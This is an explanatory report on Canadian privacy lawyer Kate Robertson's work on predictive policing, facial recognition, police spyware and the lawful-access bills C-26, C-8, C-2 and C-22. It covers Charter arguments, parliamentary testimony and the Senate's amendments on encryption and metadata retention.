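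A forecast can change how an officer sees ordinary behaviour. Robertson and her colleagues borrow an example from the American law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, in which two people act the same way but an officer stops only the one whom the software has rated as high risk, so the score is the real ground for the stop. Research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement over one's own, suggests that people can defer to technology even when they have reason to believe it is flawed.

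Racial bias in policing makes the problem worse. In *R. v. Le* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted research showing that police disproportionately target racialised and low-income communities, and said that courts should consider such findings when analysing arbitrary detention. The Crown will struggle to show that a score is reliable if it draws on records from that policing.

Vancouver's rule against using forecasts to justify street checks may not be enough. Robertson and her co-authors cite studies in which warnings failed to remove automation bias. Vancouver's force was also one of more than 140 municipal police services in Canada.

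The argument allows for some statistical reasoning. In *Chehil*, the court upheld a suspicion based on several features of an air traveller's booking because together they pointed to him. The 2020 report likewise accepts that some surveillance tools could be reliable and specific enough to contribute to an officer's grounds. These may include licence plate readers, which match a particular car rather than make a forecast about a neighbourhood.

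Section 9 may also leave a gap, because some laws let police stop drivers without suspecting them of anything. An officer sent to an area by a forecast might therefore not need individual grounds to stop a driver there. *Luamba*, a challenge to such stops in Quebec, was still before the Supreme Court in April 2026. The Asper Centre argued in that case that judges should take account of racial profiling and how it reinforces itself. In March 2026 the court decided *R. v. Singer*, which concerned police powers that judges recognise without a statute. An article in the centre's newsletter described that decision as a move towards closer compliance with the Charter.

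### Secret code and the right to a defence

Section 7 of the Charter protects an accused person's right to answer the charge, and *R. v. Stinchcombe* (1991) requires the Crown to disclose the relevant information it holds. Robertson and her co-authors argue that when an algorithm contributed to a charge, the Crown should disclose how it works, its training data and its error rates. They say that if the Crown cannot provide this information, police should not use the tool in ways that affect a person's liberty.

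Companies may claim their code as a trade secret, which can keep defendants from learning how a tool works. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let a judge use a COMPAS score in sentencing although the defendant could not learn how the tool weighed its factors. Sometimes the police do not know how their software reaches its results either. Prox said he could check whether Vancouver's forecasts were accurate but could not say why the software had chosen a location. Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico also restricts governments from demanding source code as a condition of sale, though it allows access for specific investigations and court proceedings.

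### The seven priority recommendations

The 2020 report makes twenty recommendations and marks seven as urgent. In brief, Robertson and colleagues ask that:

1. governments suspend tools that process large sets of historic police data, and any other tool that fails the test in item 3;
2. the federal government set up a judicial inquiry into the re-use of those data;
3. governments require every tool to be reliable, necessary and proportionate;
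4. police disclose which tools they are using, developing or buying;
5. provinces require impact assessments and independent validation before use, and public reports every year;
6. police never detain people on the strength of a forecast, and get a judge's approval before using surveillance tools at public gatherings or online;
7. governments and police consult outside experts, including people from over-policed communities.

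The moratorium is a temporary stop, though it could lead to permanent bans. For tools that rely on historic records, it would last until the inquiry finished. The inquiry would examine what data police hold, how biased that data is and how long police keep it, then give guidance on section 15. Other tools could continue only if they passed the three-part test, and facial recognition would stop immediately.

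Under that test, a tool is reliable if someone independent has verified that it works. It is necessary if police need it for a stated objective and have no reasonable alternative, including not using it. It is proportionate if the objective justifies its costs, risks and harms. A highly accurate facial recognition system could still fail the test, for example because police had built it from millions of photographs taken from the internet.

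Safeguards such as audits, training and limits on data are milder than halting use of the tools. Robertson and her co-authors recommend several of these safeguards, but only for tools that pass the threshold questions. Robertson argues for halting use first because courts see the harm late. She told the Canadian Human Rights Commission that she knew of at least one racialised person in Ontario whom police had wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. She described the tools to National Magazine as "dangerous experiments" of "questionable utility". Chicago abandoned its list of people at risk of involvement in shootings in January 2020, after the city's inspector general questioned its reliability.

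Those failures are a reason to demand proof before police use a tool. But Vancouver's burglary forecasts pose very different risks from a live scan of faces in a crowd, and the failures do not show that every tool needs the same treatment. A blanket stop would also prevent field trials that might show whether a low-risk system works.

### Toronto's AI policy and the response from governments

The Toronto Police Services Board, the civilian body that oversees the city's police, chose regulation over a general moratorium. In 2021 it consulted the public on a draft policy for new AI technologies. According to the PIAC, a public interest advocacy group, the draft would guide police in assessing a tool's risks at the outset and tracking its performance, effects and public concerns.

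Robertson co-wrote the main submission discussed here, which sets out a joint legal position. LEAF (2021), the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, names her, Suzie Dunn and Kristen Thomasen as the writers of its joint submission with the Citizen Lab. *Submission to the Toronto Police Services Board's Use of New Artificial Intelligence* (Thomasen, Dunn and colleagues, 2021) lists eight authors, including Khoo.

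The submission proposed 33 amendments. Thomasen and colleagues wanted concrete guidance on how to classify risk, independent experts to vet the tools, and attention to the difficulty of assessing a private company's product. They also wanted the policy to cover AI that Toronto police already had, not just new purchases. The group argued that police use of AI should not be treated as inevitable (*Police use of AI technologies must not be seen as inevitable*, Law Times).

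Others were divided on the draft. In a letter from the Toronto Police Service (2021), the service's equity and human rights unit called it "a crucial first step". The PIAC concluded that it would not ensure that new tools avoided introducing or perpetuating bias. In February 2022, the board adopted a policy that sorts tools by risk and forbids police to adopt those in the "extreme" class.

That policy overlaps with the 2020 report's calls for prior assessment and public reporting, but that does not prove the report caused it. The policy also binds only one city's police. The proposed moratoriums are not in effect nationwide, as Vancouver's later forecasts and Edmonton's body-camera trial show.

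In 2024, Robertson and Veronica Arroyo made a submission on guidance for biometrics (data about the body, such as fingerprints and face images). The 2020 report had already recommended that governments regulate how long police keep such data and require its prompt, automatic destruction when police lay no charge or the case ends without a conviction.

In April 2026 a student working group at the Asper Centre was preparing proposals on AI and policing under the same Charter sections on expression, search, detention and equality. Its members had found that police were already using AI to help obtain search warrants, a use that does not fit neatly into the 2020 report's three categories.

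## What has Robertson argued about spyware, lawful access and cross-border data sharing?

Since 2023, much of Robertson's work has been about how police and security agencies obtain private data rather than how they analyse it. She argues that an independent judge should approve this access in advance, and that governments should not be able to order companies to weaken the security of their own networks.

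### Spyware and the Ontario Provincial Police

Robertson and seven co-authors wrote Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025), an investigation of Paragon Solutions, a company founded in Israel in 2019 that sells mercenary spyware called Graphite. Paragon claims to have safeguards against the kind of abuse associated with its competitor NSO Group, which makes the spyware Pegasus.

The researchers mapped servers that appeared to belong to Paragon and its customers. They traced the internet address of one Canadian customer to the OPP's general headquarters, according to Global News' *Israeli spyware may have been used by Ontario police, report alleges*. The force did not deny the allegation.

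The evidence tying the servers to Paragon is fairly strong. All Global News' *Researchers name six countries as likely customers of Paragon's spyware* reports that some web pages on Israeli addresses carried the label "Paragon", and that a digital certificate listed "Graphite" as the organisation. The evidence against the OPP is weaker because it rests largely on one internet address. It suggests that the force was a customer but does not show that officers infected anyone's phone, and the researchers wrote only of "possible links". Paragon's American executive chairman, John Fleming, replied before publication that a summary of the findings contained "several inaccuracies". He said he could not be more specific without further details, according to Deibert in *Paragon's Spyware*.

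Other Ontario forces do use spyware, which police call "on-device investigative tools". A 2026 Toronto Star investigation, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Ontario Police Are Fighting to Keep Their Spyware Secret*, found police using them in Windsor, Toronto and Peel Region. In one case police announced 23 arrests, 279 charges and the recovery of vehicles worth more than $9 million. Police and government lawyers were fighting to keep secret how the tools work, what safeguards apply and which companies sell them.

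Robertson and Song-Ly Tran argued in the magazine Policy Options (2025) that Canada's laws are too old to control these tools. Its wiretap rules are decades old, and spyware can give police access to everything on a phone, whereas a wiretap captures conversations. To install spyware, police rely on a general warrant, a Criminal Code power for techniques that no other law covers. Parliament first introduced that power to allow video surveillance. Khoo, Israel and Robertson explain in *(Un)forced Errors* (2026) that police need a further authorisation to intercept private communications.

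Police use of spyware is subject to some regulation, since judges approve its use on particular targets. But a judge who sees one application at a time does not decide which companies police may buy from or how much the public should know about the purchases.

People in Canada are also targets of foreign spyware. In 2018 researchers found Pegasus on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, an exiled Saudi activist and permanent resident of Canada, who had been exchanging messages with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The Citizen Lab attributed the infection to an operator linked to Saudi Arabia.

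### Four connected bills

Robertson's evidence to Parliament has centred on four federal bills. C-26 and its successor, C-8, concern network security, while C-2 and C-22 concern lawful access. The subjects overlap because a government that can give orders to a telecommunications company could order it to make its network safer or easier to tap.

| Bill | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
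| C-26 | Network security | Passed both chambers but lapsed before becoming law |
| C-8 | Network security, replacing C-26 | Passed the House of Commons; before a Senate committee in May 2026 |
| C-2, Parts 14 and 15 | Lawful access | Shelved by ministers, then reintroduced with changes in C-22 |
| C-22 | Lawful access | Passed the Senate with amendments on 3 December 2026; back before the House |

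### Network security: C-26 and C-8

Bill C-26 would have let the federal government impose cybersecurity rules on telecommunications companies and other critical infrastructure. In 2023 Robertson and Lina Li of McGill University's law faculty wrote a submission analysing it under the Charter. Their proposed amendments built on a 2022 report by Christopher Parsons, then at the Citizen Lab. In 2024 Robertson and Deibert published an article criticising the secret powers the bill would create over telecommunications networks.

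She also made a submission to the Senate, which the Citizen Lab summarised. She mainly objected that the bill would let the government order companies to compromise their encryption, and would let it collect personal information from them without a warrant and pass it to security agencies. The Senate returned the bill to the House to fix drafting errors, and it lapsed.

Bill C-8 revived the plan. The House added protections for encryption, but Robertson still objected to the collection of data without a warrant. Under section 15.4, the industry minister could demand information from telecommunications companies and share it with the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the country's electronic spy agency. CSIS normally needs Federal Court approval to get private data from these companies, and the CSE may not direct its activities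 at people in Canada. In her *Submission to the Standing Committee on National Security, Defence and Veterans Affairs* (2026), Robertson argued that the bill would let the agencies obtain data through the minister that they could not collect directly.

In January 2026 a House committee voted to require independent judicial approval for some of the bill's orders, but a procedural ruling then threw out the amendments as beyond the bill's scope. Robertson told senators on 25 May that she could not understand how the most important safeguard in section 8 of the Charter could be out of scope.

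She also warned them that the bill barred the minister from ordering companies to intercept private communications but did not mention metadata, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. A court might infer from this omission that Parliament meant to allow the interception of metadata, so she wanted the limit in the statute and not in later regulations.

The Department of Justice says people have weaker privacy interests in "regulatory and administrative contexts". Robertson replied that the companies are regulated but their customers are not. Aaron Shull of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, took her argument seriously but urged senators to pass the bill, according to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026). He said courts give regulators more latitude than criminal investigators to compel information. He also pointed to oversight by review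 bodies, court review after the fact and a mandatory review of the law after five years.

They also disagreed about the consequences of being wrong. Robertson did not want important legislation dragged into a "swamp of constitutional litigation". Shull thought litigation would be courts doing their job, and that further delay would leave networks exposed to foreign hackers. His argument is persuasive for technical data about a company's equipment, but less so for customers' locations and contacts, since customers have no part in the regulatory relationship.

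### C-2 and foreign requests for data

Parts 14 and 15 of Bill C-2, the Strong Borders Act, contained new powers to obtain data. Robertson's June 2025 report *Unspoken Implications*, which she wrote alone, examined how these powers could help Canada carry out two data-sharing arrangements.

One is the Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, an international cybercrime treaty. The protocol is meant to speed up the exchange of electronic evidence between countries. The other is a possible agreement with the United States under its CLOUD Act, which allows the US government to make agreements that let each country's investigators demand data directly from companies in the other.

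The government has confirmed part of her reading. According to Khoo and colleagues, Justice officials acknowledged at a technical briefing on C-2 that some provisions were intended to let Canada implement the protocol, and said other tools for cross-border cooperation were foreseeable. The link to a CLOUD Act agreement is more of an inference, although Canada and the United States have been negotiating one. In May 2026 the leaders of two US House committees wrote to Canada's public safety minister about C-22 and said they looked forward to "prompt collaboration" on an agreement.

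An example shows what is at stake. Suppose foreign police want to know who is behind an account with a Canadian email company. Under the rules carried into C-22, a request could proceed as follows:

1. The foreign authority sends Canada a request under an agreement between the two countries.
2. Canada can grant it on "reasonable grounds to suspect", a low legal standard. The conduct under investigation need not be a crime in Canada, according to the civil liberties coalition ICLMG.
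3. The email company hands over the data.
4. Foreign law then governs how police use the data. The treaties give the account holder no remedy if the transfer violates that person's rights.

Under a CLOUD Act agreement, American investigators could send a US order straight to the company. Robertson has written that surveillance under the agreement "would no longer require oversight from Canadian authorities or judges".

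The case for these agreements is that companies abroad often hold evidence of ordinary crimes, and formal requests between governments can take months. Canadian police would gain faster access too. Khoo and colleagues do not dispute that foreign evidence is useful. If Canada goes ahead, they would require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, exclude political offences and discriminatory investigations, assess the other country's human rights record, and set rules for deleting data.

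They also accuse the government of breaking its own policy, which requires it to notify Parliament and explain a treaty before tabling legislation to implement it. They asked the House committee to suspend its study of Part 1 of C-22 until the government complied. Robertson made a related argument in *Trump Wants to Tap Your Phone. Ottawa Might Let Him*, published in The Walrus in May 2026.

### The UN cybercrime convention

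In July 2026 Canada signed the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which it had declined to sign at the official ceremony less than a year earlier. Robertson criticised the decision to sign on Law Bytes, law professor Michael Geist's podcast. According to the Citizen Lab, she described the convention as a cross-border surveillance and evidence-sharing agreement that Canada had originally opposed.

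Ministers emphasised the convention's child protection provisions and described its human rights safeguards as among the strongest in any international criminal justice treaty. Geist (2026) notes in *A Surveillance Treaty in Disguise* that the signature does not create binding obligations. Canada would have to ratify the convention first.

### What C-22 would require of companies

Robertson's most detailed work on lawful access is *(Un)forced Errors*, which she wrote with Khoo and Tamir Israel, director of the privacy programme at the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA). They sent it to the House committee studying C-22 on 28 May 2026 and published a polished version on 2 June. The paper contains 18 recommendations.

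Most of the dispute concerns Part 2 of the bill, which would create the Supporting Authorized Access to Information Act. Cabinet could make regulations imposing duties on a class of "core providers", and the public safety minister could order any other electronic service provider to do the same things. The duties fall into three groups:

- building and maintaining the technical ability to extract information and give authorised officials access to it;
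- installing equipment that helps them get access;
- keeping metadata for a set period, which was up to one year in the bill as introduced.

The third duty would not cover message content, web browsing history or social media activity. The version of the bill that the House passed limits retention to six months, according to the Dispute Index's *Canada Bill C-22* (2026).

Police would still need legal authority, usually from a judge, to obtain a particular person's data. Khoo and colleagues accept this but argue that the abilities themselves are dangerous. They suggest the government could order, for example, a tool that secretly resets a suspect's email password and later restores the old one, or a way to add hidden accounts to a private group chat. These are their own projections, not government plans, and are based partly on guidance to Australian police.

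They also object to how many businesses the bill would cover. Its definition of an electronic service is so broad that a library or restaurant offering Wi-Fi could qualify. Australian officials listed McDonald's as an example of a business covered by a similar law. The authors would apply the duties only to telecommunications carriers and only for wiretapping, as the United States and New Zealand do.

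The government argues that a company may be unable to find information quickly, check its accuracy or send it securely in a form investigators can use, according to Narcity's *MPs get an earful from opponents of 'lawful access' bill*. Senator Pierre Dalphond asked why Canada should demand less of Apple, Google and Signal than the United States does. The comparison is weak because the American law he cited excludes messaging services, as Geist (2026) points out in *I Obviously Believe It Can*.

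### Encryption

Bill C-22 lets a company refuse an order that would introduce a "systemic vulnerability". Public Safety Canada relies on this exemption to argue that the bill does not require backdoors, according to *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026).

Khoo and colleagues found several gaps in the exemption as introduced. It applied only to weaknesses in the company's own service, so a Wi-Fi operator might still have to develop a way to install spyware on phones that connect to its network. It covered encryption and authentication, but other protections only if the government added them by regulation. It also might not stop the government from requiring an app to scan messages on the user's phone before encrypting them.

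They argue more broadly that criminals and foreign spies can exploit access built for police. They cite Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that compromised American telecommunications networks. They also cite tests in which the US National Security Agency found a security flaw in every switch it examined that complied with the American wiretap law. These examples show that access systems are hard to secure, even when the law imposes narrower duties than C-22 would, but not that every order under the bill would create a similar weakness.

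Robertson warned in a Globe and Mail article that C-22 endangered Canada's national security, and she testified on the bill before the Senate's national security committee. That autumn, a Citizen Lab researcher argued that AI-driven cyber threats had changed significantly since June, making built-in weaknesses harder to justify. Signal told committees in both chambers that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service, and the censorship-evasion company Psiphon plans to leave if the bill passes, according to Mackay (2026), in *Toronto-Based VPN Provider Plans to Quit Canada Over Lawful-Access Bill*.

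### Metadata

Under current law, police can get a judge's order requiring a company to preserve, for 90 days, data it already holds about a specific person. C-22 would allow the government to make companies keep metadata about all their users, including data they don't currently collect. Khoo and colleagues warn that this could produce an archive of people's contacts and movements. A messaging app, for example, might have to start collecting its users' precise locations.

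They consider this "almost certainly unconstitutional". In *R. v. Laroche* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an order restraining the use of property could be a seizure under section 8 even if the owner kept the property. They reason that forcing a company to keep personal information for investigators is also a seizure, and that the government cannot justify it for people who are not suspected of anything. An Alberta judge found a provincial retention law unreasonable under section 8 in 2025, and the European Union's highest court has repeatedly rejected indiscriminate retention. Neither court's rulings bind the Supreme Court of Canada, and the argument, though strong, is untested at the scale of C-22.

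Public Safety officials told senators that limiting retention to metadata companies already collect "would undermine one of the key goals of the legislation". They cited signals between phones and cell towers as an example of what they wanted kept. RCMP Assistant Commissioner Richard Burchill said it would be a problem if companies could refuse to collect data because doing so did not fit their business model. Geist (2026) notes in *Doubling Down on Metadata* that C-2 did not require retention, which makes it harder to present the requirement as essential.

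### What the authors would remove, and what Parliament changed

Khoo and colleagues want Part 2 withdrawn entirely and two provisions removed from Part 1. One states that police need no warrant for publicly available information, and the other that they need none to receive information someone volunteers. The government presents both as clarifications of existing law. Khoo and colleagues reply that Canadians keep some privacy in public, as Robertson had argued in 2020, and that a company cannot waive its customers' Charter rights by offering their data to police.

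If Part 2 survived, they wanted it to ban any order that would weaken or bypass encryption, and to make orders and regulations expire after one year. They would replace metadata retention with a duty on telecommunications carriers to preserve, for 30 days, specified data they already hold. They also wanted the government to show that each duty was strictly necessary for investigating serious crime or protecting national security, and proportionate to its effects. Robertson and her co-authors proposed a similar test for police algorithms.

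The House passed C-22 on 18 June 2026 after the government cut short the debate. In November the Senate committee adopted 11 amendments. It voted ten to two to require cabinet and the minister to be satisfied that each duty they impose is necessary and proportionate, a standard law enforcement witnesses had opposed. It also tightened the definition of a systemic vulnerability but kept an exclusion for risks that affect only people subject to a warrant.

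The committee defeated a proposal to limit retention to metadata that companies already collect, and a motion to reconsider it failed on a 6–6 tie. On 3 December the full Senate voted 49 to 13 against an amendment that would have stopped the government from forcing companies to decrypt information or weaken encryption under Part 2. Senator Tony Dean argued that the amendment would erode powers police had sought for more than two decades, and that it was unnecessary because the bill did not affect end-to-end encryption.

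The Senate then passed C-22 by 58 votes to 6, with three abstentions. The House must now decide whether to accept the changes. The government supported eight of the 11 committee amendments but opposed the requirement of necessity and proportionality.
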